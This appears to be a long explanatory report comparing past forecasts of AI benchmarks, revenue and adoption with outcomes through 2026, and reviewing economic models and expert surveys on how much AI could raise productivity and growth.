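### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers by mid-2025.

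Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* puts the gap between the most and least accurate groups at 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles. The difference was not statistically significant. A sample of the educated public scored far worse, at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

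On AI, both groups expected much too little. The table shows the probability they gave to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
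| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these are treated as yes-or-no forecasts, the superforecasters' average Brier score is about 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58, both much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving every outcome a 50% chance.

The superforecasters must have made up for their larger errors on AI by doing better on other subjects, such as climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 320,000 from superforecasters and 600,000 from experts. The experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters on both subjects, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology.

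Taken individually, neither superforecasters nor experts were more accurate than two simple rules, assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of all participants' forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's forecast, but no more accurate than extending the trend.

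The scores are also little help in deciding whose long-term views to trust, because participants who did well on the 38 questions were no more or less worried about catastrophe by 2100 than those who did badly. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion, with rewards for good arguments, had barely changed either side's views.

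### Forecasts for 2025

Forecasters who followed AI closely did much better over a single year. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people predicted where AI would be at the end of 2025. AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, recruited most of them through its newsletter and X. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, whereas the researchers in Grace and colleagues' survey gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2047.

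Participants could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result:

| Question | Level when the survey began | Median forecast | Result | Ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
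| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% | 73.0% |

Across the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of the ranges contained the result, close to the 80% expected from well-calibrated forecasts. The largest miss was on Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 points too low. Epoch AI found two likely reasons in participants' comments. Some participants judged the test to be hard and didn't extrapolate from the existing trend. Others thought AI companies would avoid reporting high scores because these might suggest their models could carry out cyberattacks.

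The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks, because while the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24%, up from the previous best of 2%. More than half of the rise to 40.7% had happened before the later participants answered. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, o3 beat the earlier participants' median forecast for the end of 2025 a year ahead of time.

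Revenue was the biggest surprise. The forecast started from an outdated figure of $4.7 billion, but revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. The outdated figure explains about $6 billion of the $14 billion error. The rest arose because revenue grew almost fivefold in a year, faster than the median forecast implied.

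Cotra, who came third in the survey, made the same mistake, predicting $17 billion. Cotra was too optimistic about every benchmark except FrontierMath, and points out that this is the opposite of the usual view that people underestimate test scores and overestimate how useful AI will be.

### Todd's scoring in October 2026

The next year's benchmark results surprised even people who expected fast progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), who writes about AI and is a member of the LEAP panel, compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

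Todd's own forecasts were among the bolder ones on the panel:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by the spring |
| Share of work done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
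| OpenAI's and Anthropic's annualized revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The LiveCodeBench Pro result warrants caution because it depends on few problems. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post on these forecasts noted that the hard set then had 15 problems, so each was worth almost 7 points. The median expert forecast a score of 14% for 2026, and GPT-5.2 scored 33%, a difference of about three problems.

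The FrontierMath forecast was much more clearly wrong. Todd expected AI to reach 97% only in 2030, but it came within three points of that in 2026. The AI Digest participants also did better with less information, as their median forecast for the end of 2025 was higher than the one Todd later made for the end of 2026.

Todd gives two reasons for underestimating progress. First, progress had sped up in 2024, but Todd's forecasts assumed a pace halfway between the old and the new. Second, Todd underrated how quickly a low score can rise. Suppose a benchmark score goes from 2% to 4% in six months. Adding two points every six months gives a forecast of 12% two years later, but if the score keeps doubling, it reaches 64%. The doubling has to stop near 100%, but by then the first forecast is far too low.

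AI's progress in research mathematics surprised people even more. In the 2024 round of Grace's survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, according to Todd, who had given this a 7% chance by December 2027. If the solution stands, that forecast's Brier score is 0.86. Murphy and colleagues found LEAP's experts more optimistic than the researchers in Grace's survey, but the median expert gave only a 60% chance that AI would solve or help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040.

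Revenue exceeded even the figures in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances to superhuman ability within a few years. In the scenario, the largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion. Overall, though, Todd reports that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario, a pace at which something it placed 18 months ahead would take 20 to 26 months. The delay doesn't necessarily count against the scenario's authors, who described the course of events they thought most likely but gave later dates as their medians.

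Todd suggests a rule of thumb that when company leaders say something will happen in six months, we should expect it in six to 18. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is much harsher. By September, it had settled five well-known predictions and judged only one correct, about the gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. The misses included Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce that year, and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

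The two verdicts differ partly because the Ledger counts a prediction as wrong if it comes true a year late, while Todd counts it as nearly right. The Ledger also picks the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be the boldest. But Todd's rule judges Musk's prediction too leniently. In November 2026, almost a year after that deadline, no model met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

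### Who chose the questions, and when they were scored

Todd's conclusion about who forecasts best depends on the forecasts chosen for comparison. LEAP panelists gave numerical answers to fixed questions, but company leaders chose what to predict and often left the terms vague. Todd also worked out the six-to-18-month rule after seeing the results, so it still needs testing on new predictions.

The choice of questions also favored people who expect fast progress. AI Digest's survey was meant to track a view of the future like *AI 2027*'s, and about half of its questions were about benchmarks related to AI research. Researchers usually build new benchmarks that existing models do badly on, so scores have plenty of room to rise. The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament covered more subjects, and optimistic forecasts scored well on its AI questions but poorly on its climate questions.

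Scoring forecasts before their deadline introduces another bias. Suppose ten people forecast a benchmark's top score at the end of the year, and five forecasts turn out too low and five too high. By October the top score may already have passed all five low forecasts, but the high ones can't be proven wrong until December 31. A review in October would therefore count only underestimates as misses.

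Todd's review, published in October, scored some forecasts before they were due. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high, but it can't count as a miss yet. Epoch AI waited until the end of 2025 to score its questions and found some forecasts too high and others too low. Early scoring doesn't explain the largest misses, though, such as a forecast of 32% on FrontierMath, where AI has since scored 94%.

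A harder problem is that all these results come from one period of fast progress. In the 2022 tournament, the experts gave each of the four AI outcomes a probability between two and four times as high as the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, the ratios would multiply:

2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

The evidence would then favor the experts' forecasts by 65 to 1. If all four results reflected only faster progress in language models, they would count as roughly one result, and the ratio would be less than 4 to 1. The second figure is probably closer to the truth, since language models produced all three benchmark scores.

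Cotra's forecasts also erred in different directions in different years. After being too optimistic about most benchmarks in 2025, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of 2026, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. In November, METR estimated GPT-6 Astra's time horizon at about a working week, well above Cotra's median.

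On the 2025 questions, participants who expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030 forecast benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected it later. Epoch AI notes that people can agree on future scores and still disagree about what they mean. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away, differ crucially on what the scores mean.

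### The missing upheaval

In November 2026 the writer Richard Hanania argued that people in the AI industry had made two different predictions, that AI would improve very quickly and that it would transform the world. He considers the first clearly correct, and says this makes it "even more puzzling" that growth, job losses and changes in daily life have not followed.

The records of the two kinds of forecast do differ:

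| Subject | How forecasts compare with results so far |
|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Much too low in the 2022 tournament, close for 2025, mostly too low for 2026 |
| AI companies' revenue | Too low for 2025 and 2026 |
| Use of AI at work | Slightly too low |
| Growth and employment | Most forecasters expected no large effect yet, and none has appeared |

The last row weakens Hanania's objection. Todd also predicted that most of the economy would carry on as normal for a while, and says most forecasters agreed. The lack of upheaval so far is therefore evidence against people who expected it by now, such as Altman in his forecast about agents joining the workforce, but not against the typical LEAP panelist. Most economic forecasts in these surveys are for 2030 or later. For example, the 2022 tournament has questions due in 2030 on labor force participation in rich countries and on software's share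 of US GDP.

Hanania is right, however, that a good record of forecasting AI capabilities is weak evidence that forecasts of economic effects will be accurate. Epoch AI thinks forecasters did worse on real-world effects partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from. In the AI Digest survey, forecasters expected public concern about technology to reach 2%, partly because some thought job losses would alarm people, but it reached about 0.6%.

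Forecasts of adoption have been both too low and too high. AI assisted slightly more work at the end of 2025 than most forecasters expected, though the gap is within the uncertainty of such measurements. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the industry, had predicted that a major retailer would make more than 5% of its online sales through AI agents, and graded that prediction a miss. Of its ten predictions from 2025, it counted two as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong.

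The lack of upheaval fits a slower view of AI better than forecasts of immediate disruption. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet. In his slides on the work, Narayanan says AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades". But many people who expect large effects in the 2030s also predicted one or two quiet years, so those years don't show that the process will take decades.

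Weak productivity figures are ambiguous too. *AI anxiety*, a February 2026 article in the newsletter Faster, Please!, reports that fewer than one in five US business establishments were using AI. It also describes the productivity J-curve, in which companies first spend money on data, training and new procedures, and measured output can fall before it rises. If the theory is right, poor early figures are as compatible with large gains later as with no gains, so the theory can't be tested unless it gives a date by which the gains should appear.

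Revenue is the strongest evidence that AI is improving on more than tests, because customers are paying for it. Revenue more than tripled between December 2025 and July 2026, even if xAI is left out of the later figure. But revenue of $100 billion is only about 0.3% of annual US output, which is roughly $31 trillion, and some of the money comes from other countries. AI companies can therefore beat every revenue forecast for several years before their sales are noticeable in national statistics.

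## Economic models that turn task measurements into growth estimates

National statistics show little effect from AI so far, so economists have to forecast its effect on growth from individual tasks. They estimate which tasks AI can help with and how much it saves on each, then add up the savings across the economy. Their forecasts range from less than a tenth of a percentage point of extra growth a year to total growth of more than 30% a year.

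### Exposure ratings: judging tasks without testing AI on them

The usual starting point is a set of exposure ratings. The best known come from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), in which Eloundou and colleagues rated the tasks in O*NET. A rater reads a task's description and judges whether a language model could at least halve the time a person needs for it, without lowering the quality. There are three ratings:

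- **No exposure:** the model saves little or no time, or makes the result worse.
- **Direct exposure:** a chatbot such as ChatGPT could halve the time on its own.
- **Exposure with extra software:** the model could halve the time only if someone built further tools around it.

Suppose an occupation has ten equally important tasks, of which two are directly exposed and four are exposed only with extra software. Its exposure is 20% if only the directly exposed tasks count and 60% if all six do. Eloundou and colleagues mostly use a middle measure that gives half weight to the tasks needing extra software, making the occupation's exposure 40%.

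People rated some of the tasks and GPT-4 rated all of them. Their ratings matched exactly about 66% of the time. They agreed on whether a task had direct exposure 81% of the time, but the correlation between their answers was only 0.22. As with the Remote Labor Index's graders, agreement can be high simply because most answers are "no".

The ratings are judgments about whether a language model would save time on a task, and nobody ran a model on the tasks to check. The human raters knew language models well but came from a narrow range of occupations, which Eloundou and colleagues call a fundamental limitation. GDPval does test models on tasks, but its public set covers only 208 O*NET tasks, while the ratings cover more than 19,000, including physical work. The ratings also assume that a person does the task with AI's help, whereas GDPval gives the whole task to the model.

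### Acemoglu's estimate, step by step

To get from tasks to the whole economy, economists often use a version of Hulten's theorem, which holds for small changes:

gain in total factor productivity ≈ share of GDP in affected tasks × average cost saving on those tasks

If tasks that make up 10% of the economy become 20% cheaper, the economy can produce the same output for 2% less. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, splits each half of the formula into two inputs:

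| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | Eloundou and colleagues' ratings |
| Share of those tasks on which AI would be worth its cost | 23% | A study of computer vision |
| Average saving on labor costs | 27% | Experiments in customer service and writing |
| Labor's share of costs, adjusted for exposure | 57% | Acemoglu's estimate |

The first two inputs give the share of the economy that AI affects within ten years:

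0.199 × 0.23 ≈ 0.046, or 4.6%

The other two give the average cost saving. Labor's share matters because the formula assumes that AI saves only on wages, not on buildings or machines:

0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.154, or 15.4%

Multiplying the two results gives a productivity gain of about 0.7% over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. In a US economy of about $31 trillion, that would be worth roughly $220 billion a year by the end of the decade.

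The 23% figure is the weakest input. It comes from a study of how often US firms would find it worthwhile, at the prices of the time, to use AI for tasks that involve recognizing images. Acemoglu applies it to all exposed tasks for the next ten years, so the estimate doesn't account for AI becoming cheaper.

### Ten times the gain from different inputs

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, use the same formula but choose three of the inputs differently. Changing them one at a time shows how much each matters:

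| Change | Exposed | Worth the cost | Labor saving | Extra growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 19.9% | 23% | 27% | 0.07 points |
| Broader measure of exposure | 60% | 23% | 27% | 0.21 points |
| Computing costs fall 22% a year | 60% | 50% | 27% | 0.46 points |
| A third experiment, with programmers | 60% | 50% | 40% | 0.68 points |

The largest step, a threefold increase, comes from a broader definition of exposure, not from a difference in what AI can do. The 60% comes from a study that rates the abilities an occupation needs instead of its tasks, and Aghion and Bunel acknowledge that it isn't a share of GDP. The broader definition probably includes tasks on which AI saves less, so multiplying the 60% by a 40% saving from tasks that suit AI well may overstate the gain.

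The second change is better supported, because the cost of computing has fallen for decades. If that cost halved every year, about 80% of exposed tasks would be worth doing with AI within ten years. The growth estimate ranges from 0.07 points a year, using the lowest published value for each input, to 1.24, using the highest.

Aghion and Bunel also estimate a gain of 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points without using the formula. The higher figure assumes that AI will raise productivity growth as much as electricity did in Europe in the 1920s, from 1.8% to 3.1% a year. The lower figure assumes that AI will match computers and the internet, which raised US productivity growth from 1.4% to 2.2% between 1996 and 2007. Growth then fell to 1%. If AI followed this second pattern, growth would be faster for about a decade and then slow, unless AI also sped up the discovery of new ideas.

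Other forecasts vary widely. According to Karger and colleagues, the OECD expects AI to add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to annual labor productivity growth in highly exposed countries over ten years. The Wharton Budget Model projects a total gain in productivity and GDP of only 1.5% by 2035.

### Putting a benchmark result into the formula

Benchmarks could replace some of these guesses. As an illustration, the table below keeps Acemoglu's other inputs and takes the labor saving from GDPval's cost calculation, which includes the time people spend reviewing the AI's work and redoing failed tasks:

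| Source of the labor saving | Saving | Extra growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments that Acemoglu used | 27% | 0.07 points |
| GDPval, GPT-5 | 15% | 0.04 points |
| GDPval, if reviewers accepted 84.9% of results | 61% | 0.16 points |

The last row uses GPT-5.5's win-or-tie rate as the acceptance rate and GPT-5's running and review costs. The rise in savings from 15% to 61% reflects a large improvement on the benchmark, but it adds only 0.12 points a year to the growth estimate. If such large savings led firms to use AI for all exposed tasks instead of 23% of them, the estimate would rise to 0.69 points. A capability test can't measure that share, because it depends on firms' decisions.

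The illustration also treats GDPval's tasks as typical of all exposed work. The formula needs an average weighted by what the economy spends on each task, but benchmarks usually weight tasks equally. Suppose AI saves 50% on one task and 10% on another. The simple average is 30%, but if firms spend four times as much on the second task, the weighted average is 18%.

A model's score working alone may also be a poor guide to what people achieve with it. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 500 professionals did consulting, data analysis and management tasks, some with one of 13 AI models and some without AI. On tasks that needed no outside tools or actions, people without AI earned an average grade of 3.5 out of 7. The best models working alone scored about 6, but people using AI averaged about 4.3, no matter how good their model was. These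 users improved the weaker models' drafts but made the best models' drafts worse.

A firm could avoid this loss by using the best models' work unedited, but it would then have to decide which results to trust. The tasks took 20 to 60 minutes, so people may add more value on longer projects where they have information the model lacks.

### How much do falling AI prices matter?

AI prices are falling much faster than the 22% a year in Aghion and Bunel's calculation. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions fell from $0.30 a question in January 2025 to $0.0004 less than 18 months later.

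How fast prices fall depends on the task and on how long ago a model first reached a given score. Prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics but 7- to 10-fold in games. The price of achieving a given score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, and at 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that AI companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competitors catch up. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates that range from about threefold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance.

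A 13-fold fall in price would hardly change the savings in GDPval, because it would cut GPT-5's fee from about 76 cents a task to 6 cents while the review still cost $86. Lower prices matter more for agents that work for hours. An agent that spends $150 on a freelance project would spend about $12 after the same fall, which could make AI worthwhile on many small projects that it can already do.

These figures also measure the decline at a fixed score, so a firm that always switches to the newest model may not see its bills fall. One reader of Roodman and Bye's post pointed out that AI companies have been selling at a loss, so some of the decline may not last.

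### Why the formula fails for large changes

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* also puts its results into Acemoglu's formula. People with AI earned 81% more per minute than people without it, under a system that paid a fixed amount for each acceptable task. Each year of progress in AI models cut task times by another 8%. Extending that trend for five years gives a productivity gain of 175%, and the paper arrives at a gain of about 20% for the economy over ten years:

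0.199 × 1.75 × 0.57 ≈ 0.20

But the formula requires a cost saving, and no task can become 175% cheaper. Someone who works 2.75 times as fast takes 64% less time, and using that figure reduces the result from 20% to about 7%. Aghion and Bunel also treat productivity gains as cost savings, but their error is smaller because a 40% productivity gain reduces the time needed by 29%.

For changes this large, even the corrected formula is only a rough guide. Suppose workers spend half their time on tasks that AI can speed up and half on tasks that it can't, and that each unit of output needs both in fixed proportions. As AI frees up time, workers divide it between the two halves:

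| Speed on the affected half | True gain in output | Share × productivity gain | Share × cost saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times as fast | 4.8% | 5% | 4.5% |
| 2 times | 33% | 50% | 25% |
| 10 times | 82% | 450% | 45% |
| Unlimited | 100% | Unlimited | 50% |

For a small change, all three columns show nearly the same figure. For a large one, multiplying by the productivity gain gives far too high a figure, and multiplying by the cost saving gives too low a one. Output can at most double, however fast AI gets, because people still have to do the other half of the work.

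*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) calls such tasks "weak links" and builds a growth model around them. Tasks in the model can partly substitute for one another, but the elasticity of substitution is below one, so plenty of one task can't fully make up for a shortage of another. With an infinite supply of every task except one, total output would equal the output of that one task.

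Weak links also affect when the gains come. In the example with fixed proportions, output can at most double when AI does half the work. Automating another tenth of the work raises that limit to only 2.5 times the original output, but going from 89% to 99% raises it from about 9 times to 100 times. This is why Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will speed up only after AI has taken over the vast majority of weak links.

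Jones and Tonetti's history of US automation suggests that Acemoglu's formula also misses most of the long-run benefit of automation, because it counts only a one-time saving on each task. A firm automates a task when a machine becomes as cheap as a worker, so the switch itself saves almost nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the difference has been at least 3 percentage points a year, and that without any new automation after 1950, US productivity growth up to 2023 would have been 87% lower. The estimate depends on how many tasks firms automated each year, however, and Jones and Tonetti got those numbers by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they call "heroic".

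### The case for explosive growth

The formula also leaves out the possibility that AI will do research. New ideas make every worker and machine more productive, so automating research could raise growth across the economy. Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek reviewed models of this process, whose outcomes range from a modest acceleration in growth to output that approaches infinity within a finite time.

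Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, define explosive growth as world output rising at least 30% above its previous peak in a single year. They give three arguments for expecting such growth if AI can do nearly everything people do.

The first argument is about feedback. Today an economy can build more machines but can't quickly produce more workers. If AI can replace workers, investment can increase both, and more output pays for more AI workers and more research. In their simplest model, output depends on productivity A and capital K, which includes the AI workers:

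Y = A × K^β

Suppose β is 1, so that doubling the capital doubles both output and the resources available for research. New ideas get harder to find, but the evidence that Erdil and Besiroglu cite implies that doubling research eventually raises productivity by a factor of 2^0.32, or about 1.25. Output therefore rises 2.5-fold, which allows an even larger increase in capital and research in the next round. Growth keeps accelerating as long as β is above 0.68.

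The second argument needs no new ideas, only cheap AI workers. In this model, growth exceeds 30% a year if:

cost of an AI worker ≤ (share of output invested)^(10/7) × $150,000

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that hardware with the computing power of a human brain costs about $15,000. At that price, an economy would have to invest about 20% of its output, which is normal for a rich country. If an AI worker cost $50,000, the economy would have to invest 46%. Their estimate of the brain's computing power is very uncertain, and they assume that AI software uses computing power as efficiently as the brain does.

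The third argument is that fast automation could cause a temporary surge in growth. In the fixed-proportions example, raising AI's share of the work from 50% to 95% raises the limit on output tenfold. If output rose tenfold over eight years, it would grow 33% a year during that period, even if growth then stopped.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate about an even chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. They warn against confidence in that figure because it relies on growth models used far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them.

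### Replies to the case for explosive growth

Jones and Tonetti's model also produces explosive growth, but only after machines have taken over the last weak-link tasks. If automation continues at its historical pace, growth reaches just 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, income in the model becomes infinite around 2060. No real economy can have infinite income, so the model stops being useful at that point. The paper is preliminary, and its numbers may change.

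The argument is therefore largely about how soon AI will be able to do the last tasks, and how much the economy can grow before it can. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) also traces most of the disagreement to weak links. *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), another reply to Jones and Tonetti, compares their fastest scenario, in which growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, with its author's forecast of at least 30%. The author's forecast is higher mainly because it assumes earlier automation.

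Research has weak links too. Aghion and Bunel note that AI can propose millions of new materials, but someone still has to make and test them. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* summarizes another limit, which Phil Trammell raised in July 2026. Even with millions of AI researchers, progress may depend on how well they can divide a problem, coordinate their work and combine the results. If step B needs the result of step A, a second researcher can't start step B until step A is finished.

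Regulation could also hold back growth, but Erdil and Besiroglu doubt it would for long, because countries that each stand to gain from going ahead would have to keep cooperating. They also complain that critics seldom calculate how much a bottleneck would slow growth. Jones and Tonetti have since done so, but their answer depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which economists have estimated mostly from periods when machines could do far less than they can now.

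### Models that start from AI's progress

Some newer models include AI's progress directly instead of assuming a fixed list of exposed tasks. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) estimates the share of tasks AI can automate from the computing power companies devote to it, and links that share to investment and growth. Users can change the assumptions. The default scenario had the world economy growing by 23% in 2027, which astonished the hosts of *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast by two economists. The statistics so far show no sign of such a jump.

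*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, takes a more cautious approach. Its inputs include the share of tasks AI affects, how widely firms use it, and how often it replaces people instead of helping them. The model limits AI to cognitive work and sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5. In the paper's three scenarios, AI makes US GDP 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% higher in 2030 than it would otherwise have been.

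In the most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Growth reaches 15% a year, but nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and wages in cognitive jobs are 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI. Wages in other jobs are 34% higher, because AI increases demand for the work it can't do. The scenarios barely differ before 2028, so the small effects in today's statistics are compatible with all three.

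In this model, automated research raises labor productivity by well under 1% by 2030, even in the extreme scenario. The effect is small because physical tasks such as laboratory work still slow research, and new ideas take time to accumulate. Korinek and colleagues think the true effect is probably larger, because their model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation.

They attach no probabilities to the scenarios, and the pace of AI in each is an assumption. They also tried replacing the assumed pace with the expectations of 10,980 US adults, who estimated when AI would be able to do eight cognitive tasks and how widely people would use it. With the median answers, the projected rise in GDP was about 8% by 2030, close to the middle scenario.

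*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses measurements instead. It separates improvements that let AI do the same tasks with fewer resources from those that let it do longer tasks. Its central estimate for the second kind uses METR's finding that time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, which is almost sevenfold growth a year. It attributes 46% of the growth in time horizons to better algorithms and the rest to more computing power.

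The model also requires an estimate of how much additional work a longer time horizon makes possible, which depends on how quickly tasks become rarer as they get longer. Suppose the share of tasks still out of reach halves each time the horizon quadruples. If the horizon grows sevenfold in a year, about 62% of the remaining tasks would come within reach. If long tasks are more common than this assumes, the same growth would automate much less.

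The paper estimates this from the lengths of 96 METR tasks. But METR chose these tasks to test AI models, not to represent researchers' work. If METR added more long tasks, the paper's forecast would change even if AI and research stayed the same.

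## Surveys of economists under three scenarios of AI progress

Korinek and colleagues assign no probabilities to their three scenarios, so the scenarios don't show which future economists expect. Karger and colleagues asked respondents how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress is by 2030, what would happen to the US economy in each case, and what they expect overall, given all their uncertainty.

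The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public, who answered between October 2025 and February 2026. About half of the AI experts worked at AI companies, and the rest were policy researchers. The survey took eight hours on average, and economists and AI experts earned $100 an hour. Respondents saw past data for each question and explained their forecasts in writing.

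### Three pictures of 2030

In the slow scenario, AI is "a capable assisting technology for humans". In the moderate one, it is an effective collaborator in creative, corporate and technical work. In the rapid one, it competes with "the best human minds and workers" and can surpass them. Each scenario covers several kinds of work:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software | AI handles "roughly half" of jobs that take an experienced person about 8 hours | AI can tackle "almost all" jobs of up to 5 days | "No human freelance software engineer can outperform AI" |
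| Research | Good literature reviews, but rarely new solutions to hard problems | Automated labs with human assistants make rapid improvements | Projects that took years take days, weeks or months |
| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that need only normal editing | Novels that could win a Pulitzer Prize |
| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some homes, more slowly than most people | Do so in any US home, as fast as most people | Do so in any home in the world, and fix the plumbing |

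A capability counts only if the computing costs no more than a 2025 professional would earn for doing the same work, and the AI is usually at least as reliable as professionals. Suppose a developer paid $60 an hour takes eight hours to write a program, and developers get nine out of ten such programs right. AI meets the standard if it also gets nine out of ten right and the computing costs no more than $480 per program. An agent that gets only half of them right doesn't meet it, even at $5 per program.

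The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely people use it.

Respondents estimated the probability that, at the end of 2030, an expert panel would most often choose each scenario as the best match for actual AI progress. Their answers therefore depend partly on how they expect the panel to judge, as in LEAP's version of the question. On average, economists gave the slow scenario 38.6%, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. Among the groups surveyed, the public gave the rapid scenario the highest probability, 18.1%, and superforecasters gave it the lowest, 12.6%. Karger and colleagues report that AI experts and economists gave similar probabilities of moderate or rapid progress, 62% and 61% respectively.

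These averages hide wide differences. A quarter of economists gave the slow scenario 16.8% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more.

### Growth within the range of past experience

The table shows each group's median forecasts. Growth is the annual average over five years, and labor force participation is the share of adults who are working or looking for work.

| | Growth 2025–30, overall | Growth 2025–30, if rapid | Growth 2045–50, overall | Growth 2045–50, if rapid | Participation 2050, overall | Participation 2050, if rapid |
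|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

The overall forecasts are close to the 2.4% average of the past five years but higher than most official and private forecasts. Karger and colleagues compared the economists' 2.5% for 2025–30 with nine other forecasts, eight of which were between 1.9% and 2.1%. For 2045–50, the two forecasts available for comparison were 1.3% and 1.6%.

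If AI progress is rapid, economists expect growth that the United States has seen before, though not recently. Karger and colleagues note that growth last exceeded 3.5% over a ten-year period in 1992–2001. Growth in the rapid scenario is a percentage point a year higher than in the economists' overall forecast, which would make the economy 25% larger by 2050. The 5.3% growth that AI experts forecast would be well above anything the country has sustained in recent decades, but no group's median comes near the 30% that Erdil and Besiroglu call explosive.

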